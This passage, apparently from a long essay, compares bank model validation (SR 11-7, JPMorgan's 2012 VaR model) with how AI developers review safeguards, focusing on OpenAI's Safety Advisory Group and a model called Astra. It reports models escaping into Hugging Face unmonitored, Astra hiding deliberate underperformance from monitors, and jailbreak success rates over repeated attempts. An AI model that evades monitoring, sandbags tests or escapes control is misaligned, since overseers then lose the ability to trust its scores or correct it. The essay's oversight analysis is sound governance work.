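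For fifteen years the main American text on the subject was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The regulators observed that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, and may think a model is safe simply because its results look good. User complaints therefore correct errors in only one direction. Lenders will quickly complain about a loan model that overstates risk, but they won't complain about one that understates it until the loans go bad.

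### A validation, step by step

Suppose the bank's new loan model predicts how many small businesses will default. Someone enters it in the inventory so that validators know it exists. The inventory lists every model that the bank uses, is building or has recently retired. Each entry records the model's purpose, any limits on its use, who built it, who validated it and when the next check is due. A variation that warrants separate validation gets its own entry.

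The bank then rates the model by importance. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the British counterpart to the American guidance, the rating combines the model's complexity with its materiality, such as how much money and how many customers depend on it. A high rating brings stricter validation, so a builder under time pressure would prefer a low one. The regulator expects validators to reassess the rating independently.

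The validator next asks whether the design makes sense. The builders may have fitted the loan model to loans made between 2012 and 2019, when the economy was growing. It could match those data perfectly and still badly underestimate defaults in a recession. The validator reads the builders' documents, questions their assumptions and compares their approach with alternatives. She will need to talk to the builders, who know the model best, but the American regulators warned against treating a developer as an objective or sole source.

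The validator also runs her own tests. She might raise interest rates by a point to see whether the estimate changes by a plausible amount, enter extreme values to find where the model breaks down, and check that the code does what the documents describe. She can also compare the results with those of another model, called a benchmark. If the two agree, that is some evidence for the loan model, though both may have been built on data from the same good economic years.

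Once the bank has enough results, the validator back-tests the model by comparing its forecasts with what happened. Suppose the bank has 20,000 borrowers, the model predicts 300 defaults in a year, and 390 occur. If defaults were independent, chance alone would rarely push the total more than about 35 away from the forecast, so a gap of 90 would be strong evidence against the model. But a recession hits many businesses at once. The validator has to work out whether a flawed model or a bad year caused the gap, and the model's defenders will usually favor the second explanation.

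Her report sets out the faults and what the bank should do about them. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that learns of significant deficiencies should keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until they are resolved. For example, the bank might let its lenders use the loan model only for loans below $100,000 while the builders add data from a recession. If the faults go too deep to fix, the bank should reject the model. If a necessary test is impossible because the data don't exist, the bank should record the gap, tell senior managers and add other controls to compensate.

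Risk-control staff may allow a model to be used before its validation is finished, but the regulators wanted any such exception to be temporary, with a timetable and limits on use.

Validation continues after the model is in use. Staff watch for changes in the market or in the bank's customers, and they count how often loan officers override the model. If overrides keep improving the results, the model probably needs rebuilding. The 2011 guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year. The regulators thought these checks particularly important in good economic times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

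### Incentives, competence and influence

Validators can complete all these steps without changing anything. The 2011 guidance therefore relied on effective challenge, which the Federal Reserve and OCC defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes". Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

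Validators have better incentives when they are separate from the people who build the model. The regulators wrote that validators should generally not be responsible for developing or using a model, and should have no stake in whether it passes. They thought separate reporting lines could help, but that independence should be judged by "actions and outcomes". They also accepted that developers and users might do some validation work best, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work of its own.

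The regulators suggested tying validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased their reviews were. This goes further than removing a reviewer's launch bonus because it gives her a reason to look for faults. It only works if a suitable person judges the quality, and a head of lending who wants the model approved would be a poor choice.

Competence means technical skill and familiarity with the business that will use the model. A skilled statistician who has never seen a small firm's accounts may not notice that the loan model treats a seasonal dip in cash as a sign that the firm is failing.

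Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from higher management. The regulators wanted validators to be able to challenge developers and escalate their findings, and to report to someone senior enough to get faults fixed. As a practical sign of influence, they suggested a record of cases where the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation. If a validator's work has never led to a change, the builders may simply be excellent, but that explanation is less plausible after fifty models.

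*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a challenge has no value if any one of the ingredients is missing. This is a little too strong, because an expert without formal power can still persuade people. But the paper is right that a bank can't make up for a validator's lack of influence by hiring someone cleverer.

The three ingredients cover most of the six tests of independence. Incentives include reporting lines and pay, and influence includes the power to block. The 2011 guidance called for adequate resources but set no minimum time for a validation, and it did not call for banks to tell the public when a validator objected. The outsider most likely to learn of an objection is a bank examiner, who works for the regulator and can read the file.

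### JPMorgan's new risk model

Nine months after SR 11-7 was issued, JPMorgan Chase, America's largest bank, approved a model that halved the reported risk of one of its offices. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reconstructs what happened.

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits and held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. JPMorgan limited the office's value-at-risk, or VaR, an estimate of the daily loss that the office should exceed on only about one trading day in twenty.

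In January 2012 the growing portfolio pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the limit until the end of the month. According to the email requesting his approval, a new VaR model was on its way and would cut the investment office's figure by 44%. An analyst in that office had developed the model. So the office that had too much risk was building the model that would measure it, and senior managers knew roughly what the result would be before anyone had finished validating the model.

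JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was separate from the investment office, approved the model on 30 January. The office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach, and the traders kept buying. The net face value of the portfolio's contracts grew from $51 billion to $157 billion during the first quarter, and the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion over the year. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

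The *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), the bank's own investigation, explains how the model passed review. Its developer had never built a VaR model. Staff ran it by copying figures by hand from one spreadsheet to another. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the model's estimate of how much prices move. The reviewers asked for only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results well enough. They also attached conditions to their approval, including work on the spreadsheets, which the office did not complete. The investigators found some evidence that pressure from the office had hurried the review and might have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws.

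The 2011 guidance recommended testing the old and new versions of a model against actual outcomes before switching, and reconsidering the switch if the new version did no better. That comparison would have helped here, and there was good reason to insist on it because reported risk halved in the month when the office needed such a reduction.

The model doesn't explain the whole loss. Traders chose the trades, and the investment office exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, mostly without much consequence. Managers who ignored those limits might have ignored an accurate VaR as well. But the case shows that having a separate review group is not enough, because JPMorgan's group lacked the time to do the job properly and the influence to enforce its own conditions.

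### Whether banks' own models understate risk

One disaster is weak evidence about the typical bank. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied Germany, where from 2007 banks could use their own models, once regulators had approved them, to calculate the capital they held against loans. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so the economists could use the German central bank's register of large loans to compare loans under the two systems at the same time.

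The banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low, a large error when only a few borrowers in a hundred default. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than loans made under the old one, yet the banks held less capital against them.

This could have been an honest mistake, since few people building a model in 2007 expected the financial crisis. But the banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under the new system, which suggests that their loan officers knew these loans were riskier than the models estimated. Some of the underestimation therefore looks more like the auditors' false readings in Gujarat than like unconscious bias. This evidence is indirect, because a bank may charge more for many reasons, and the people setting the interest rate were not necessarily the people building the model.

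*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied trading instead of lending, at 18 very large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2012. It counted exceptions, the days on which a bank lost more than its own VaR. If a bank's VaR is the loss it should exceed on one day in a hundred, it should have slightly more than one exception every two quarters. Banks' reported risk was less reliable when they had less capital to absorb losses. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had on average more than one extra exception in the following quarter.

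Turbulent markets could produce the same pattern without manipulation, because they reduce a bank's capital and also cause models fitted to calmer days to underestimate risk. To address this, the economists used a threshold in the capital rules at which the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly, and found further support for a causal link. The evidence for deliberate, or at least motivated, underreporting is therefore fairly good, though the sample is only 18 banks and nobody observed how they chose their figures.

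Neither study compared banks that had strong validators with banks that had weak ones. The closest evidence comes from *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013), which scored the risk management of just over 70 American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people, and earned a salary closer to the chief executive's. The study used pay to measure the officer's standing, on the theory that banks listen to the people they pay well.

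Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst trading days. Higher scores were also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses over 1995 to 2010 as a whole. These results are encouraging, but a cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the officer would have contributed little to the results. The economists tried to account for such differences between banks, but banks did not appoint risk officers at random. The index also measured the whole risk department, not model validation alone.

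The studies support two modest conclusions. Institutions that benefit from low risk estimates tend to produce them, even when a regulator has approved their models. Giving the people who check risk more standing probably helps, though nobody has measured well by how much.

### The rules since April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the American regulators replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance called SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still requires the people doing it to have expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

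The new text drops much of the detail about independence. It no longer says that validators should have no stake in the result, mentions their pay, or gives risk-control staff explicit authority to restrict a model's use. It does tell banks to be clear about potential conflicts of interest, including misaligned incentives between the groups that develop and validate models, but it states that the quality of a validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure".

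The change is smaller than it looks, since the 2011 guidance already put outcomes ahead of reporting lines. There is also a decent argument for it, because JPMorgan had the right structure and a poor review, and a bank with a handful of models may not need a separate department to check them. But structure is much easier to verify than rigor. An outsider can find out in an afternoon whether the validator reports to the head of lending, but would have to redo a good part of her review to find out whether it was rigorous. If a poor review is discovered only through the bank's losses, it is too late to prevent them.

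The new guidance also puts less pressure on banks to comply. The Federal Reserve states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

Generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, are "not within the scope of this guidance" because regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that used Heron to assess loan applications would have to work out suitable controls under its general risk management. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC's bulletin on the change, announced that regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

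Banks also have to decide for themselves how to control AI agents that help with validation. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) points out that a bank that compares an agent with validators working by hand may credit the agent with finding a discrepancy that an ordinary automated test had already reported. An AI developer that used agents to review safeguards could make the same mistake.

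Britain has remained stricter about structure than the United States. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks that use their own models to set capital to give validators and developers separate reporting lines, to give validators access to the board so that they can raise concerns, and to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole system. These expectations, known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. In April 2026, the month the Americans loosened their guidance, the British regulator extended SS1/23 to the models these banks use in stress tests, according to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*. The regulator also clarified that a bank need not comply before it gets permission to use its own capital models.

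| | US guidance, 2011 | US guidance, 2026 | UK expectations, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the result | Validators should generally have none | Not mentioned directly; banks should address conflicts of interest | Validators should have none |
| Reporting lines | Separation can help | No separation required | Separate lines for banks that set capital with their own models |
| Validators' pay | Tie it to the quality of the validation | Not mentioned | Separate incentives are one way to protect impartiality |
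| Later reviews | At least once a year | Depends on the model | Depends on the model's rating |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | No exclusion by type of technology |

The last cell reflects the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) summary page, which applies the principles to every type of model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology. Under Britain's broader scope, banks can't leave out a language model because it is hard to validate, even if they don't know how to validate it.

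### How far the analogy with AI holds

An AI developer could adopt much of the routine with little change. The inventory would list each combination of model, safeguards and type of access, because Heron with a biology classifier carries different risks from Heron sold to vetted laboratories without one. A reviewer would recheck whether Heron had crossed a capability threshold, as a validator rechecks a model's rating. She would also run some attacks herself, much as the engineers in Gujarat took their own readings.

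AI developers should also adopt the banks' practice of conditional approval, but JPMorgan's experience shows that someone has to enforce the conditions. If Heron's reviewer approves a limited release on the condition that engineers fix the classifier within six weeks, the company needs to decide in advance who will withdraw access if they miss the deadline, because the launch team will be busy with the next model by then.

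Changing a test needs particular care. Suppose Heron fails a biology test, the safeguard team proposes another that it considers better, and Heron passes. The new test may be better, just as JPMorgan's old VaR model may have had faults. A sensible rule would be to run both tests, report both results, and have someone outside the team explain the difference before the company relies on the new one.

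The comparison is weaker for checking forecasts. A bank with an accurate one-day-in-a-hundred VaR will have two or three exceptions a year. If it has ten, the model is almost certainly wrong, because chance would produce that many less than once in 3,000 years if one day's result doesn't affect the next. International rules on bank capital have long required banks with too many exceptions to hold more capital.

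Suppose an AI developer estimates that its safeguards will let through one catastrophe every hundred years, when the true rate is one every ten years. The chance of three years without a catastrophe is 97% at the estimated rate and 74% at the true rate. A reviewer would therefore learn very little from three such years, though they would probably still reassure everyone.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the shortage of historical data and the complexity of the risks among the unsolved difficulties in modelling frontier AI risk. But developers can count some narrower outcomes that occur often, such as attackers getting past a classifier, and compare the failure rate in the safeguards report with the rate in use. A reviewer should ask for those comparisons, though, like back-checks, they can't show whether the residual risk is acceptable.

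The system under review also changes faster than a bank's model, so an annual review would be of little use to Heron. Bank validation mostly assumes that an approved model will behave consistently until the next review, as *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) observes. Heron's company may update the model, give it new tools or change its instructions within weeks. Even if the company changes nothing, attackers will look for new ways around the classifier and share the ones that work. Borrowers adapt to credit models too, but few deliberately try to break them.

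Banks can also hold extra capital against the chance that a model is wrong, an option the 2011 guidance mentioned. An AI company can leave a wider safety margin by assuming a model has a capability when this is uncertain, or by limiting who can use the model, but no financial reserve could undo a pandemic.

Banks and AI developers also differ in who suffers from a mistake. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* describes model risk management as a general discipline that is not intrinsically financial, which is mostly right, but *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* defines its scope as decisions in which the institution must bear the model's errors. JPMorgan's shareholders paid for the $6.2 billion loss, so its board had a selfish reason to want strict validators. Bank failures can also hurt the public, which is why regulators take an interest.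 An AI developer's board has less of a selfish reason to want a strict reviewer, because inadequate safeguards mostly harm outsiders. That reviewer therefore needs more protection than a bank's validator does.

Government examiners can also read a bank validator's reports, question her managers and ask why the bank ignored her. This access doesn't guarantee that they will act on warning signs. The OCC had dozens of examiners assigned to JPMorgan, but Senate investigators found that the agency asked no serious questions when the bank told it about the breached limit and the new VaR model. After the losses, though, regulators could demand the files, and in 2013 American and British authorities fined the bank about $920 million. No public examiner works inside an AI developer and routinely reads its adequacy reviews, so the reviewer's standing depends largely on the company's own rules.

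## OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional group of its own leaders, reviews whether safeguards are adequate. It advises the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision.

The rules for the SAG are in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because, as Constantin reported, the company thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes the company as still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training runs. Version 2 is still the fullest account of how the SAG works, and OpenAI used the cybersecurity thresholds in it to rate Astra in September.

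### From report to decision

Suppose OpenAI had built Heron. The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report deals with the risk. If it is unclear whether Heron is covered, the SAG decides. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards or tests because they can reuse earlier ones. This saves a lot of work, but it gives the launch team a reason to argue that an earlier model's report is still good enough.

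The SAG then reads the capabilities report. It can decide that Heron has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more thorough tests. It also approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. These early powers matter because a model that falls below every threshold needs no safeguards report.

If Heron has crossed a threshold, the safeguards report must show that each plausible route to harm is closed. For malicious users, OpenAI accepts three kinds of claim: that attackers can't get dangerous help out of the model, that monitors will catch them before they do too much harm, or that the people with access won't misuse it. One claim may be enough for a given route.

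The report doesn't automatically fail when the red team gets past Heron's classifier. Its author can instead argue that monitors would ban an attacker in time, or that only vetted biologists will have access. The new safeguard may well be better, but switching to it is also a convenient way to keep the launch date, so the SAG should ask whether anyone tested the new claim as rigorously as the old one.

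OpenAI suggests some useful measurements, such as how much effort a red team needs to succeed and how quickly engineers fix a known bypass, but the framework sets no pass marks. Its overall standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised stronger requirements for what this phrase means in practice, but the SAG must still decide how much risk is too much. The wording at least puts the burden of proof in the right place, because the SAG can recommend release only if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient. Its doubts should therefore count against the launch.

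The SAG also considers the models that other companies have released. This allows the marginal risk argument, which holds that a release adds little risk because other developers' models already pose it. The argument has some merit, because if anyone can already use a rival's model to learn how to attack a power station, Heron's refusal to explain it protects few people. But every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the others.

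OpenAI allows itself to lower its required safeguards only after confirming that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions would prevent a secret race to the bottom, but OpenAI could still gradually and publicly weaken its safeguards as the least careful developer weakens its own, provided OpenAI stays slightly more protective.

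The conditions also apply only when OpenAI adjusts its requirements, but the SAG considers other companies' models in every safeguards review. The SAG could find Heron's residual risk acceptable partly because of a rival's model, without OpenAI announcing anything.

If the SAG is not satisfied, it should make recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks". Read literally, this is harmless. If selling Heron only to vetted customers would be as safe as delaying it for six weeks, the SAG should recommend the restricted sale. A group that never asks for needless delays may also find it easier to get a delay when one is necessary.

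Reviewers seldom know, though, that two remedies are equally good. A vetted laboratory, for example, might have a careless employee or a stolen password. The aim of being non-disruptive encourages the SAG to choose the milder remedy when in doubt, and it makes the launch schedule partly the reviewers' concern. American bank regulators gave model validators nearly the opposite incentive when they suggested judging validators' influence by how often their work had led the bank to change a model.

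The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides whether to release Heron and accepts the residual risk. They can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Some such rule is sensible, because a deadlocked group shouldn't be able to keep a dangerous model in service. But the framework already has a fast track for urgent risks, and this rule isn't limited to emergencies or to decisions that make the model safer. So the chief executive could release Heron on 1 June while the SAG was still waiting for the red team's second report.

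### How independent the SAG is

OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair, so the person who receives the advice chooses the advisers. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. If major releases come about every 110 days, as Gomez and colleagues reported, a member will review about three major models before needing the chief executive's support for another term. Leadership can replace a member who objects too often by waiting a few months for the term to end, without dismissing them. OpenAI wants the short terms to bring in fresh perspectives. A single three-year term, with no reappointment, would also do this and would give members less reason to please leadership.

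The framework has no rules about SAG members' pay, shares or other duties. It doesn't bar the head of a product, or anyone else whose bonus depends on a launch, from serving on the SAG. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion and that the company was preparing for a very large stock-market listing. A member with shares stood to lose a lot from a badly timed delay.

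The SAG has better access to evidence. It receives both reports and all other relevant material, and it can ask for more tests or independent experts' opinions. However, it has no guaranteed minimum review time, and it depends on leadership to fund the safeguard work.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can't block a release, but its objections may be hard to hide inside the company. OpenAI has committed to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. If the chief executive overruled the SAG on Heron, an engineer who asked for the summary could find out. This is a good rule that takes little effort to follow.

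The summary might still omit that SAG members were divided. The chair makes any final decision the SAG needs, so the SAG could recommend releasing Heron even if nearly half its members wanted to wait. OpenAI promises less to the public than to employees. It commits to publishing its reasoning for a major deployment, but not what the SAG recommended.

### The board's Safety and Security Committee

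Under the framework, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports from leadership, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course. The framework does not give the SAG its own way to report to the committee, so if the chief executive rejected the SAG's advice on Heron, the committee would ordinarily hear about it from the chief executive.

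The committee gained power in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for written commitments. Under those commitments, the committee is part of the nonprofit's board and can require stronger safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

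At the time of the restructuring, the committee had four members. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who sat on the nonprofit's board but could attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. The other three members, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, sat on both boards. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board.

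Formally, this committee is a much stronger check than the SAG, because it can stop a release and the chief executive does not employ its members. The overlap between the boards weakens it. A director who helped plan the company's year may find it hard to set that plan aside when reviewing Heron later that day. The duty to ignore shareholders' interests should help, but instructions to be impartial did not remove the agents' bias in the experiments by Moore and colleagues. The committee also needs to know when there is something to review, and its members are outside directors with other work who can't read every safeguards report for signs of trouble.

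### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The SAG judges evidence that other people gather, so it matters whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. The Financial Times reported that it did, and OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) repeated the newspaper's account without adding an independent source, so the claim still rests on one newspaper's reporting.

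The Next Web noted that the change came weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and shortly before the company's planned stock-market listing. In July, OpenAI had folded its safety work back into its research division, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had left. It had already dissolved two safety teams. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

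The two accounts are partly compatible, because a specialist can work alongside the engineers and still report to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The specialist's independence depends on who sets their goals and pay. If Jain does, the cybersecurity lead can report bad news about a model without worrying what its product manager thinks. OpenAI's statement covers the reporting line but not who sets pay.

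The Hugging Face breach supports the argument for putting risk specialists beside the engineers. The Preparedness team still existed when the models escaped, yet nobody was monitoring them. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's new monitoring scans every token (a small piece of text that a model processes), is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing cost. People who run the training systems are better placed to build such monitoring than people who write assessments of those systems.

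But the breach doesn't show that engineers judge risk better. They worked most closely with the model that escaped, and evidently they hadn't insisted on monitoring it either.

The SAG continued to operate after the reorganisation, but the change affects the evidence it reviews, because the people who build a safeguard may now also choose its tests. The SAG's power to ask for further tests and outside opinions has therefore become more important.

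### Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its rules to Astra, a model with exceptional hacking ability. After several days of internal tests, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

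A model meets the Critical threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not yet done. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update.

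OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it stopped certain training runs for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, then resumed smaller ones under tighter controls and held back some larger ones for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety. On 28 August, with new security requirements in place, OpenAI restarted a large training run. Four days later, it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

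It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise. In its defence, it didn't know in early August that Astra was Critical, and by the time it was sure, it had put new requirements in place. But OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, which would mean the duty to halt began on 6 August. The order of events is also a problem for independence, because whoever set the requirements for a Critical model did so with a finished model waiting, and could see which requirements Astra would be able to meet. OpenAI would have been under less pressure if it had written the standard in 2025.

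The Critical rating suggests that OpenAI's process can produce an unwelcome result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes an experiment in which Astra had to break into a widely used web browser without expert guidance. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some defences, and after another 12 hours against the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which OpenAI could have cited to argue for a lower rating.

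But a Critical rating can also help the company commercially. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards sales of cyber defence as a crucial source of revenue, and customers can infer from the rating that the product is powerful.

OpenAI handled a change in its biology tests well. It retired two of its tests for the Critical biology threshold and added three. It published Astra's results on both the old and new tests, and Astra fell short of the threshold on all of them. The thresholds for the new tests are preliminary, and OpenAI chose them after internal discussion and, for the most part, a survey of 14 outside experts. Still, readers can see that Astra's result did not depend on the change of tests.

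The evidence on Astra's safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of difficult cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training), compared with 59% for its predecessor. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. The test measured the model alone, so the case for release depends heavily on the classifiers and monitors around it.

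Four private organisations attacked Astra using some inside information about its safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits. Engineers added protections against them, and the company continued to test those protections.

The monitors also have limits. One of them reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. It doesn't cover one of the interfaces through which developers use Astra, and in another it can't always connect separate requests or pause a conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test and hide it, the monitors usually missed the deception. In the system card, OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to do this,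 "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This may matter little today, because Astra rarely misbehaved in ordinary tests, but reviewers who rely on a model's test scores should know that the model could fake them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring. It found abilities that could help Astra do so, but it had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

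OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 28 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow within days. OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI was still carrying out a new wave of red-teaming when it declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September. Developers never really finish attacking their own models, so this is not damning, but it would be useful to know whether the SAG saw those results before making its recommendation.

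The system card says little about who made the judgement. According to OpenAI, the internal safeguards report informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This probably means that the SAG agreed, but OpenAI does not say so outright. Later that month, it described the safeguards decision for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in nearly the same words. It stated the SAG's view of their capabilities more directly, saying that the SAG had found enough evidence to recommend placing both below the Critical threshold.

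| Question about the Astra release | What OpenAI has disclosed in its framework and its account of the decision |
|---|---|
| Who found the safeguards sufficient? | OpenAI's leadership |
| What did the SAG recommend? | Not stated directly |
| Who sat on the SAG? | No names |
| Did any member disagree? | Not stated |
| How long did the SAG have with the safeguards report? | Not stated |
| What counted as a pass? | Given for many capability tests, but not for most safeguard tests |
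| Did the Safety and Security Committee review the decision? | Not stated |

OpenAI has good reason to keep parts of the safeguards report secret, because attackers could use them. That reason does not apply to most of the items in the table. For example, knowing how the SAG's vote was split or how long it had the report would not help an attacker.

OpenAI published extensive evidence about Astra, including unfavorable results, and an outside expert can learn much more about the safeguards than about the people who approved them. But the public can't be sure that the published warnings match what the SAG read. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The SAG may already have had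 this warning, or it may have read the weaker version.

### Whether safety staff can object and keep their jobs

The framework gives SAG members no special protection against dismissal, but it lets any employee report a suspected breach of the rules and commits OpenAI to investigate. Whether employees feel safe reporting depends on what happens to colleagues who raise concerns.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own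 interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has secrets it should protect. For instance, while testing Astra, it found unpatched flaws in widely used software, and a careless message about one of them could help a criminal. But almost everything a safety researcher knows about an unreleased model is sensitive, so a company that wanted to remove a critic could usually find a breach. To judge the two accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three disclosed, whether METR was entitled to it, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar messages from other staff.

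The dismissals may discourage other employees whichever account is right. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They have a stake in the dispute, but the fear is plausible. Certifiers at Boeing still doubted that they could safely report problems years after Congress had made it illegal to interfere with their work. A member of the SAG who wants an outside opinion on Heron may now hesitate to write to METR, even though the framework lets the SAG seek such opinions.

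David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The pause in August supports the second claim. A resignation is weaker evidence than a dismissal, because people leave for many reasons and may be unfair to their former employer. But Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI turned its evidence into published wording, and few outsiders can check his verdict.

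OpenAI could protect its reviewers better without giving them a veto. For example, it could require the Safety and Security Committee's consent to remove an SAG member, cut their pay or decline to reappoint them after they object. It could also let SAG members write to the committee directly. The chief executive could still overrule the SAG on Heron.

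## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the chief executive together judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and which deployment plans can go ahead. This gives the RSO more power, but less distance from the business, than anyone in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice OpenAI's chief executive can ignore.

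### The process before 2026

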